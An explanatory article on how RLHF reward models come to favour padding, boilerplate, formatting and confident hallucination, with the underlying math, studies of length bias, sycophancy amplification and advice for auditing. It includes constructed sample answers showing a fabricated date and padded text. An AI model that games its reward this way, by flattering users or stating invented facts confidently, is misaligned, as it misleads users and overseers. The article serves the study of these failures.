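# Padding, boilerplate and confident hallucination as reward-model exploits in RLHF, and how sample audits detect them

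## How a small bias in the reward model becomes a habit of the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, its first and largest round of training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers want answers that people find useful. Nobody has found a formula for "useful", but most people can say which of two answers is better. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and then trains the model to write answers that score highly.

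The reward model's score is an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, the quality that the developers want. A language model can raise its score by padding answers, repeating stock phrases or confidently stating things it made up. Even a preference too slight to notice in a handful of comparisons can put a useless feature into most of the language model's answers.

### The recipe and its formulas

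Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard form of the RLHF recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT model. They hired about 40 contractors as raters and trained the model in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time, to imitate them. In the second step, raters ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts. The language model wrote an answer, the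 reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used no human labels, so nobody corrected the reward model's mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, and the copy of it from before this training is called the reference policy.

The reward model rests on an assumption about choice, the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b to the difference between their rewards:

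P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If responses a and b have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater picks a is 50%. It rises to 73% if a's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The reward gap, r(a) − r(b), is the logarithm of the predicted odds that the rater picks a. Training fits these gaps to the raters' choices by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

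The policy then maximises the reward minus a charge for changing:

average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take an answer the policy writes, find the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference policy does, and average over the policy's answers. Beta sets the strength of the charge. The KL penalty exists because a reward model is trustworthy only near the kind of answers it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. They also give the exact solution of this trade-off, which earlier work had derived:

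policy(answer) = reference policy(answer) × exp(reward / beta) / Z

Here Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy under this objective is the old policy with each answer's probability reweighted by the exponential of the answer's score.

The 2022 recipe is now used alongside other training methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test on code. Such checkers have gaps too, and none exists for a letter of condolence or an explanation of a tax rule, so reward models are still used to score open-ended answers.

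Direct preference optimisation, proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It aims at the same optimum, with a reward implicit in the policy, so the same arithmetic applies. Other variants replace the human raters with a language model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that the reward then approximates another model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots. The labels are cheaper, but they carry the language model's bias instead of the human raters'.

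### What comparisons leave open

In the InstructGPT project, two raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. Much of the disagreement is presumably random error, which is less worrying than a consistent bias. Random errors favor either response equally often, so they shrink the score differences that the reward model learns but do not create a difference where raters have no preference.

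In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that influences that are independent across raters and centred on a stable preference fade as the dataset grows, whereas a persistent push in one direction survives any amount of averaging, even when the raters never influence each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that the strain of rating work is one such push and describe how to test this, but they do not measure the size of the effect. The statistical point holds whether or not their hypothesis is correct.

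A useless feature can also earn reward when the raters have no bias. A rater compares two whole answers and records which one is better, but not why. Suppose that raters care only about research, and that in every pair in the dataset the better-researched answer is also the longer one. A reward function that gives two points for research, one that gives two points for length, and one that gives one point for each would all predict the raters' choices equally well. More pairs of the same kind would not separate them. The three functions would score a long answer with no research differently, but the dataset contains no such answer, and a policy can produce many of them in the third step of training.

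In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state, drawing on earlier theory, that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. Some differences between these reward functions are harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The harm comes from features that differ between answers to the same prompt.

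Unlike the example, real datasets include some long answers that are bad and that raters reject. How well the reward model learns to distinguish length from research depends on how many such comparisons it sees. But most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Long, bad answers may be rare in such data simply because most of the models that produced it had not yet been optimised against a reward model.

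High accuracy on fresh comparisons doesn't show that a reward model is unbiased either. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of raters and tested them on another, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. That is good evidence that the reward model generalises to new raters. But if the new raters share the old ones' bias toward a confident tone, a reward model that has learned this bias will score better on the test because of it.

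### From 60% of choices to 75% of answers

Suppose the reference policy ends 5% of its answers with a sentence that only repeats the answer. When raters compare pairs that are otherwise equal, they choose the answer with the extra sentence 60% of the time. Most people would call that a mild preference, and in a sample of ten pairs it would look like chance.

If the reward model fits these choices exactly, the extra sentence is worth

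ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

in reward. Assume also that the rest of the reward is independent of the feature, so that among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, those with the sentence and those without it have the same spread of scores on everything else. The rest of the reward then cancels, and the optimum formula gives

odds after training = odds before training × exp(0.405 / beta) = odds before training × 1.5^(1/beta)

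With beta at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58. This raises the odds of the sentence appearing from 5 to 95, or 0.053, to about 3.04. The policy that best satisfies the objective therefore adds the sentence to 75% of answers, although raters liked it only slightly more often than not.

The outcome depends heavily on beta and on the size of the tilt, as the same calculation shows for other values:

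| Beta | Share of answers with the feature, if raters choose it in 55% of equal pairs | Share, if they choose it in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 99% |

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, but it doesn't prevent this shift. At beta 0.1, moving from 5% to 75% adds about 0.17 to the penalty and about 0.28 to the average reward, which is a net gain. The penalty applies to every kind of departure, whether or not it improves the answers.

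A value of beta also means little on its own. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing beta by it. They set beta to 0.02 in one training run, but whether that is strict or lax depends on how widely the reward model's scores spread.

The independence assumption is the weak joint in the example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do without it. Their subject is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, but the derivation holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If the feature has share p under the reference policy, then at the optimum

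change in share = p × (1 − p) × (M1 − M0) / Z

where M1 is the average of exp(reward / beta) over the reference policy's answers that have the feature, and M0 is the same average over those that lack it. (Readers who go to the paper should know that its beta is the inverse of the one used here.) In the worked example M1 is 58 times M0, and the formula returns the same 75%.

Without independence, the result depends on what else the answers with the repeated sentence have in common. If they tend to be worse in other respects and the reward model scores them lower for it, M1 falls and the feature may even become rarer. If they tend to have a friendly tone that raters also like, M1 rises and the habit grows faster than the example suggests. The factor p × (1 − p) is zero for a feature that the reference policy never produces, so such a feature can't be amplified. Because the averages are of exponentials,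 a few answers with extreme scores can dominate them when beta is small. A feature can therefore spread even if answers with it score lower on average, provided the highest-scoring answers have it.

Actual training falls short of this optimum. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy that solves the objective exactly, and real runs have neither. The 75% is the figure at the optimum, so a run that stops early will end lower. Results can also be worse than in the example. Training for too long can raise the reward model's score while true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Developers who reuse a model's answers as training data also start the next round from 75% instead of 5%.

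### Choosing the best of n

A reward model can also promote a feature without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection the developers draw n answers from the unchanged policy and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that any answer with the extra sentence outscores any answer without it. Then the selected answer lacks the sentence only if all n drafts lack it, and the share with the feature is

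1 − 0.95^n

That is 19% for n = 4, 56% for n = 16, and 96% for n = 64, with no change to the language model's weights.

"Always wins" is a much stronger condition than a 60% preference. If drafts differ by several points in other ways, a bonus of 0.405 decides only the close contests, and the feature's share rises far more slowly. Shapira and colleagues give the exact rule for any feature. Selection weights each answer by its reward quantile (the fraction of answers that score no higher) raised to the power n − 1. At n = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile keeps about a fifth of the weight of the top answer, and the median answer keeps about three hundred-thousandths, so the feature's share after selection depends mainly on how common it is among the highest-scoring answers.

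They tested their account with best-of-n, using factual questions in which the user also signals a wrong belief. For each question, they sampled 128 answers, half with instructions to agree with the user and half with instructions to correct the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then ran best-of-n on an ordinary fine-tuned model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often where correcting answers had.

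This experiment is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size. The second half of the result is as important as the first because it shows that optimisation follows the sign of the gap rather than always increasing agreement. The experiment concerns agreement, so applying it to padding or stock phrases assumes that the same mathematics holds for any feature. Answers written under instructions to agree may also differ from spontaneous agreement in ways that affect the reward model's scores.

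### Why style moves more easily than knowledge

The optimum formula reweights answers that the reference policy already gives, which favours features that are already common and fit any prompt. Out of 1,000 answers on all kinds of subjects, 50 already end with the repeated sentence, and each of the 50 leads the training algorithm to reinforce it. The date of an obscure battle, by contrast, bears on very few prompts. If the policy never writes the right date during a training run, no reward can reinforce it. If the reward model does not reliably encode the date either, a wrong one may score just as well.

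A stronger version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews supporting work, in which fine-tuning mostly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens, and attempts to force in new knowledge at this stage made hallucination worse. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues, fairly, that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" well enough to test the claim, and replaces them with a measure, the length of the program needed to get strong performance out of a model. By this measure, the ability was already within reach in two recent small models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, before post-training, but post-training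 made the program much shorter.

Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. He also points to the scale of post-training, which used about 5% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model. The amount developers use has grown a great deal since. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models judge whether a text came from an AI. It found that post-training had changed weights in the early layers and altered how the model used the text to answer the question, and that its judgements got worse.

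So the strong hypothesis looks doubtful, at least for models with heavy post-training. But the argument here depends only on preference training changing the style of an answer more readily than its facts, and even Lambert describes this stage as "largely about style". A confident tone is part of style. Work reviewed in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning changes how confident a response is without changing where the model stores its facts. A model can write "It opened in 1963" or "I think it opened in 1963, but I am not sure" from the same knowledge. If raters prefer the first, training can make the model prefer that wording without teaching it anything about the opening.

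### Padding, boilerplate and confident hallucination

A surface exploit is a feature of an answer that raises the reward model's score without making the answer better. Three of them can fit into one short reply. Imagine that a user asks when the museum at Marrow Point lighthouse opened. The place is fictional, but suppose that the true year is 1978 and that the model has no reliable trace of it. It answers:

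> Great question! The Marrow Point lighthouse museum opened on 14 May 1963, after the local historian Edith Carrow donated her collection. Lighthouses guide ships at sea, and museums help communities preserve their history. In short, the museum opened in 1963. I hope this helps! Feel free to ask if you have any other questions.

The date and the historian are a confident hallucination, which is a false or invented statement with no sign of doubt. "I don't know" or a guess marked as a guess would have served the user better.

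The remark about what lighthouses and museums do and the sentence that repeats the year are both padding, which is added length or formatting with no further useful content. Padding can be true, as the remark about lighthouses is, and still be of no use to the user.

"Great question!" and the last two sentences are boilerplate, stock wording that a model repeats across answers whether or not the prompt calls for it. Boilerplate usually adds length, so the same phrase can also be padding. A reader can identify padding by comparing a single answer with its prompt, but can recognize a polite closing line as boilerplate only after seeing it repeated across many answers.

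Padding, boilerplate or confident hallucination counts as an exploit only when the reward model scores answers higher for having it. Finding one of these faults in an answer does not prove that the reward model caused it, since models invented facts before anyone trained them on human feedback. The training can even reduce made-up information. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

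## Padding: length and formatting

Length is among the best-documented surface exploits, partly because it is easy to measure. A program can count the words in every answer and compare the counts with the reward model's scores. But word counts don't measure whether the words were worth reading, and longer answers are often better.

### Why longer answers won comparisons

A rater who picks the longer of two answers is often right, because the extra length can contain information the user needs. For example, someone who wants to contest a parking fine needs to know the deadline, the accepted grounds, where to send the appeal and what it costs to lose, and an answer that omits any of these is worse. A beginner may also need an explanation that an expert would skip, and a worked calculation lets the user check the result.

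The bias arises when raters cannot easily check the content. Wang and colleagues suggest that people struggle to evaluate complex answers and treat length as a sign of thoroughness. Headings and bullet points probably have a similar effect, since they make an answer look organised before anyone has read it.

Raters' choices fit this account but do not prove it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares winning and losing answers in several large preference datasets. In about 50,000 votes by LMSYS Arena users, who pick the better of two models' replies, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. The gap was larger when GPT-4 was the judge for the AlpacaEval benchmark, where winners averaged 325 words and losers 239. It was smaller, 198 against 175, in a dataset for which GPT-4 had graded each answer on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it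 followed instructions. Zhang and colleagues think that such specific criteria have less to do with format. However, the answers in the three datasets came from different models, and the averages do not measure how much of the extra length was padding.

A reward model can turn a slight preference for longer answers in its training data into a strong one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people judged long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on the Stack Exchange forums determined which answer to a technical question was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a conversation, under instructions that made one of them less helpful. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the label in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same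 prompt, the correlation between the reward models' scores and length was between 0.55 and 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how strongly each reward model favoured the winning answer in every pair throughout training. For most pairs the margin stayed close to zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. Where the margin was large, the longer answer had usually won, and when a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length was an easy pattern in data that were otherwise hard to learn from. Balancing the data did not reliably remove the correlation between length and reward. In RLCD, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 after they made longer answers win no more often than shorter ones.

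### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from length. They trained fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a small open model from early 2023, against the three reward models. Answers got longer in every setting. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. If answers score higher only because they are longer, the scores within each group stay the same.

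| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The estimate that only 2% came from anything else is uncertain, because few answers had the same length before and after training. But when Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was still only 15%. Stack is the exception, because its answers were already close to the length limit and the policy had little room to lengthen them. Technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

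The last row of the table comes from a run with no learned reward model at all. The reward for each answer was

1 − |length / target − 1|

which is 1 at exactly the target length and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, any answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5, whether it was brilliant or nonsense. Policies trained this way beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on human or synthetic preferences.

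The judges in these contests were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and they may have had a length bias of their own, but that cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text (141 tokens on average) than training for length did (118 tokens), but it won only 48% of comparisons, while training for length won 56%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run made its answers longer but lowered its win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy filled the extra space with more descriptive text. If so, some of the added length was useful. The experiment is a stronger case against those reward models than against long answers, because by this measure training on them improved the policies little more than rewarding length alone did.

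### Lists, bold type and emojis

Zhang and colleagues studied seven patterns: length, lists, bold type, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". For each pattern of format or tone, they built 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had the pattern. An unbiased judge would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

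In one of their examples, two answers give the same correct length for a building's shadow. GPT-4 ranked the answer with more rigorous notation higher, but reversed the ranking when the researchers put some words of the other answer in bold.

The biases differed between judges. FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs but scored the emoji version higher in only 15%. Skywork-Critic, an open model that compares answers, picked the emoji version 97% of the time.

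Zhang and colleagues then tested how little biased data it takes to create such a preference. They took 71,600 comparisons, deleted those that contained bold type or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. When test answers had the same content, it scored the version with a list higher in 51% of pairs, which is close to neutral. Next they added comparisons in which the answers differed only in format and the label favoured the list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about 100 comparisons at most, the reward model favoured lists in 71.5% of pairs, rising to 77.5% at 0.7% of the data. The same share of comparisons favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

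Such a small number of examples is probably enough because the responses in each added pair differ only in format, so the reward model can fit the label only by scoring format. Ordinary datasets contain few pairs this clean, so the experiment shows how sensitive a reward model can be but gives little evidence of how biased a typical one is.

The bias also affected the policies' answers. When a reward model biased toward bold type and lists chose the best of n answers, the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started with another model, which used bold type in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%, and trained it on its own answers, using the biased reward model to choose the winners and losers.

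In the offline version of DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. Training raised the share of answers with bold type to 4.2% and the share with lists to 44.8%. In the online version, the policy wrote fresh answers in each of three rounds, and the reward model judged them each time. With the same number of prompts, bold type reached 26.9% and lists 55.6%. Once an online policy starts using bold type, the next round contains more bold answers for the reward model to favour. The researchers also replaced the reference policy after each round, so the KL penalty restrained the change within each round but not the total. Accuracy on three mathematics and coding benchmarks changed by less than four points.

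This result also occurred without deliberately biased data. Zhang and colleagues report that another team's model used bold type in 41.5% of its answers. That model was trained from the same starting point, with a reward model trained on more preference data.

### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have since curated their preference data to remove the bias toward long answers, and some reward models now err toward short ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. The oldest is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from AllenAI, are recent and score at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

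The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose solutions can vary in length and still be correct. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then told the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two to three times the length, with more explanation and the same answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

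| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa picks the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it is much longer than the incorrect one, but does no better than chance when the two are of similar length. The 83.7% therefore reflects a preference for length, and the model would presumably pick a long wrong solution over a short correct one just as readily. It would score well on a benchmark whose correct answers happened to be long.

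The newer models can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but extra words lower a correct solution's score so much that it loses more often. It is reasonable to score a rambling solution below a crisp one when both are right, but here a wrong solution can win because it is shorter. Some of the drop may be justified, since a small model that triples the length of a solution can introduce mistakes.

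Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, however, Fein and colleagues found that longer answers tended to get higher scores from all four newer models, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. This need not contradict the GSM8K result. A correlation pooled over many prompts can be positive because prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high-scoring ones, even if the reward model gives the longer of two answers to the same question a lower score. A reward model might also favour moderate length and penalise a threefold expansion.

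Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 results. The prompts and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the drop is large enough to suggest real progress.

A fixed catalogue of exploits can mislead an auditor when a reward model's length bias is reversed. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores the wrong solution higher in 19% of pairs when the correct one is concise and in 44% when it is verbose. A policy trained against it might raise its score by leaving out steps and explanations. An auditor who had learned from the older literature that reward models favour long answers would look for padding, find less of it than before and report an improvement. This is a prediction, because Fein and colleagues tested reward models and did not train policies on them, but optimisation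 can exploit a bias towards short answers as well as one towards long answers.

A catalogue can still list features worth examining, such as length, lists and caveats, but auditors have to test the reward model in use to learn whether it rewards them too much or too little. The test should compare pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, and auditors should look for missing steps as carefully as for unnecessary ones.

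Such a test needs enough pairs. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for inspecting reward models, with small ready-made probes for length and formatting. On the three length pairs, an earlier Skywork model scored the longer answers lower, while ArmoRM, another open reward model, scored long and short answers almost the same. On the two formatting pairs, the Skywork model scored the formatted answers lower and ArmoRM scored them higher.

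Nadaf treats these results as indications of direction only and recommends much larger sets. The caution is justified, because another test in the same paper suggests the opposite: pushing the Skywork model's internal activity in a direction associated with verbose text raised its score. Two pairs are also too few to show which kind of formatting matters. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 pairs for each pattern and found that ArmoRM favoured bold type in 98% of pairs but was neutral about lists.

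### How to recognise padding in an answer

Suppose that a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, and a policy replies:

> You want to know whether you can freeze cooked rice. Yes, you can freeze cooked rice. Here are the key points:
>
> - **Freezing:** Cooked rice freezes well.
> - **Cooling:** Cool it quickly and freeze it within an hour, because bacteria multiply in warm rice.
> - **Storage:** Use a suitable container.
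>
> Please note that freezers differ and your results may vary. In summary, you can freeze cooked rice.

The reply has 64 words. A 16-word version loses almost nothing: "Yes. Cool it quickly and freeze it within an hour, because bacteria multiply in warm rice." The padded version takes longer to read, and the one instruction that matters for safety is easy to miss in the middle of a list.

One way to test for padding is to delete a passage and check whether the user loses a fact, a reason, a step, a condition or a way of verifying the answer. If the user loses none of these, and the rest is no harder to follow, the passage was padding.

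The opening sentence of the rice reply fails the test because it only restates the question. Such text can still win, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues where the prompt gave a news headline about a Banksy exhibition and asked for its category. An answer that gave the category and then copied out the headline beat one that gave only the category. Restating a question is useful when the question is ambiguous. For example, "Assuming you mean the tax year that ended in April" shows the user which question the model has answered, so they can correct the model if it misunderstood.

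A closing summary is useful after two thousand words on pension options, because a short statement of the recommendation saves the user from rereading, but in a reply that fits on half a screen it repeats what the user has just read. The auditor should check whether the summary adds anything new, such as a ranking or a decision, and whether the answer is long enough for a user to want a short version.

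Formatting is useful when it helps the user find or follow something. Numbered steps let a cook keep their place, and a table makes it easy to compare prices. The bullets in the rice reply split up an answer that would fit in two sentences, and two of the three labels introduce nothing of value. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for five countries whose names start with S, and a numbered list with an introductory sentence beat five names separated by commas. To test a list, a reader can rewrite it as a sentence. The list is unnecessary if the sentence is just as easy to use.

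Caveats need the most care, because some of them are the most valuable sentences in an answer. A useful caveat states a condition and its consequence, and the warning about warm rice is useful because it changes what the user does. A surplus caveat would fit almost any answer on the subject. The warning that freezers differ is surplus because it doesn't say which freezers would cause trouble or what to do about them. Statements of doubt should be judged differently. "I am not sure of this date" can be worth more to a user than the date itself, and an audit that counted it as padding would encourage models to invent facts and state them confidently.

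Readers will still disagree about borderline passages, often because they imagine different users. A student who is new to cooking may find it useful to read why rice should be cooled quickly, which a professional cook does not need explained. Sometimes the prompt's wording or an explicit request for detail settles the question. Otherwise, it is fairest to count a passage as padding only if it would help no plausible user.

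### Padding in reasoning text

The deletion test is less reliable for the chain of reasoning that many recent models write before the final answer. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, checks the product by another method and gets the same result. Deleting the check would leave the answer unchanged, but the check was worth making because it could have caught an error. Repeating the same multiplication in the same way three times is more suspicious, but a reader of a single transcript may still be unable to tell whether the repetition made the result more reliable.

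Longer reasoning can improve results, as Lambert's point about reinforcement learning on mathematics suggests, so length is even weaker evidence of padding in reasoning than in a final answer. The reward may also not discourage waste. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward after ten lines of reasoning as after a thousand, unless the developers penalize length.

The evidence on how often this produces padding is thin. Wang and colleagues describe research that found the known length bias in process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning separately. These models gave higher scores to longer steps even when the logic was the same. Wang and colleagues also describe "stalling tokens", meaning repeated thoughts and rounds of self-correction that correct nothing, which may appear when training rewards accuracy and consistency. They summarise other researchers'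 tests and don't report how common such passages are in current models.

One method in their survey could help separate useful reasoning from filler. Researchers erased the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights and checked whether its answer changed. The answer reliably changed when the step mattered to it. They designed the method to test whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer, and they tried it on multiple-choice questions with four language models. It would not be a conclusive test for padding, because an unchanged answer could mean either that the step was filler or that the model could reach the same answer another way.

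## Boilerplate: stock phrases and verbal tics

Most stock phrases suit some prompts, but a policy can learn to use them where they don't fit. For example, it can learn "You are not alone" from answering grieving users, for whom the phrase is kind, and then write it to someone who asks how to get red wine out of a carpet.

Sometimes a stock phrase recurs because the reward model scores it highly whatever the user asked. A policy can also carry a phrase over to prompts where that phrase was never rewarded, which OpenAI believes happened with the word "goblin".

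### Reassurance for everyone

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, contains an early description of the problem. The team wanted to train a model to handle harmful requests without asking people to label the harm. They gave a language model, called the feedback model, a prompt, two answers and a written principle, such as choosing the answer a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. The feedback model returned the probability that each answer was better. The team trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained the policy against it.

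When this training went on too long, the policy could become overly harsh with users, or add comforting lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts (prompts written to provoke harmful output). In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The answer clearly rejects the idea, then tells the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offers to listen. Someone who had just suffered racist abuse might have welcomed those last lines, but this user had given no sign of needing them.

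Anthropic's previous models often answered sensitive questions with a stock phrase like "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who compared answers had rewarded evasion. The new method almost eliminated these refusals, but over-training then produced a stock reassurance.

A reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so it could learn that reassurance suits one user and not another. But it will learn this only if the comparisons make the difference clear. Suppose that a quarter of the prompts come from distressed users. For them, raters choose the answer with a reassuring line in 90% of otherwise equal pairs. For everyone else, they choose it in only 45%. Over the whole dataset the line wins 56% of the time, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would give it the same bonus everywhere:

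ln(0.5625 / 0.4375) = 0.25

With beta at 0.1 and a starting share of 5%, as in the earlier example of the repeated sentence, the optimal policy adds the line to 39% of its answers, including answers to the three quarters of users for whom raters slightly preferred to leave it out. If the reward model separated the two groups perfectly, the policy would add the line to nearly all answers to distressed users and to fewer than 1% of the others.

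Real reward models presumably fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's data may have made the distinction hard to learn, because all the harmlessness comparisons came from red-team prompts, where an answer rarely loses because it includes a kind sentence.

Bai and colleagues describe several changes that seemed to make the answers better and more varied. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, and they drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. With random drawing, a phrase that matched the wording of one principle would win less consistently, but a phrase that does well under all 16 would be unaffected.

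The team also changed the labels. Training the reward model on the feedback model's actual probability, say 0.7, worked much better than rounding it to 1. But when the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 anyway, so the team clamped them to a narrower range. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 helped slightly, and 0.4 to 0.6 helped more.

Clamping might work because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, less confident labels correspond to smaller reward gaps between the two answers. A 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6, an 80% label to 1.4, and a 60% label to 0.4. With smaller gaps, the policy gains less reward from adding another comforting sentence. But clamping doesn't change which answer is preferred, and a 60% preference was enough to spread the useless sentence in the earlier example.

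The evidence for all these remedies is thin. The team judged them "qualitatively" and gave no count of how often the stock lines appeared before and after each change, so readers cannot tell which change had the largest effect or whether another phrase replaced the old ones.

### How "goblin" got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the best-documented case, in which the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. This was a verbal tic, which Wu, Li and colleagues define in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need".

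After users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI started to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, which was understandable, because a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be so rare that someone reading a few hundred answers might never see it.

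The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model was "Nerdy". Its system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the user's message) told the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent, per response, under Nerdy as elsewhere. If the models had just picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

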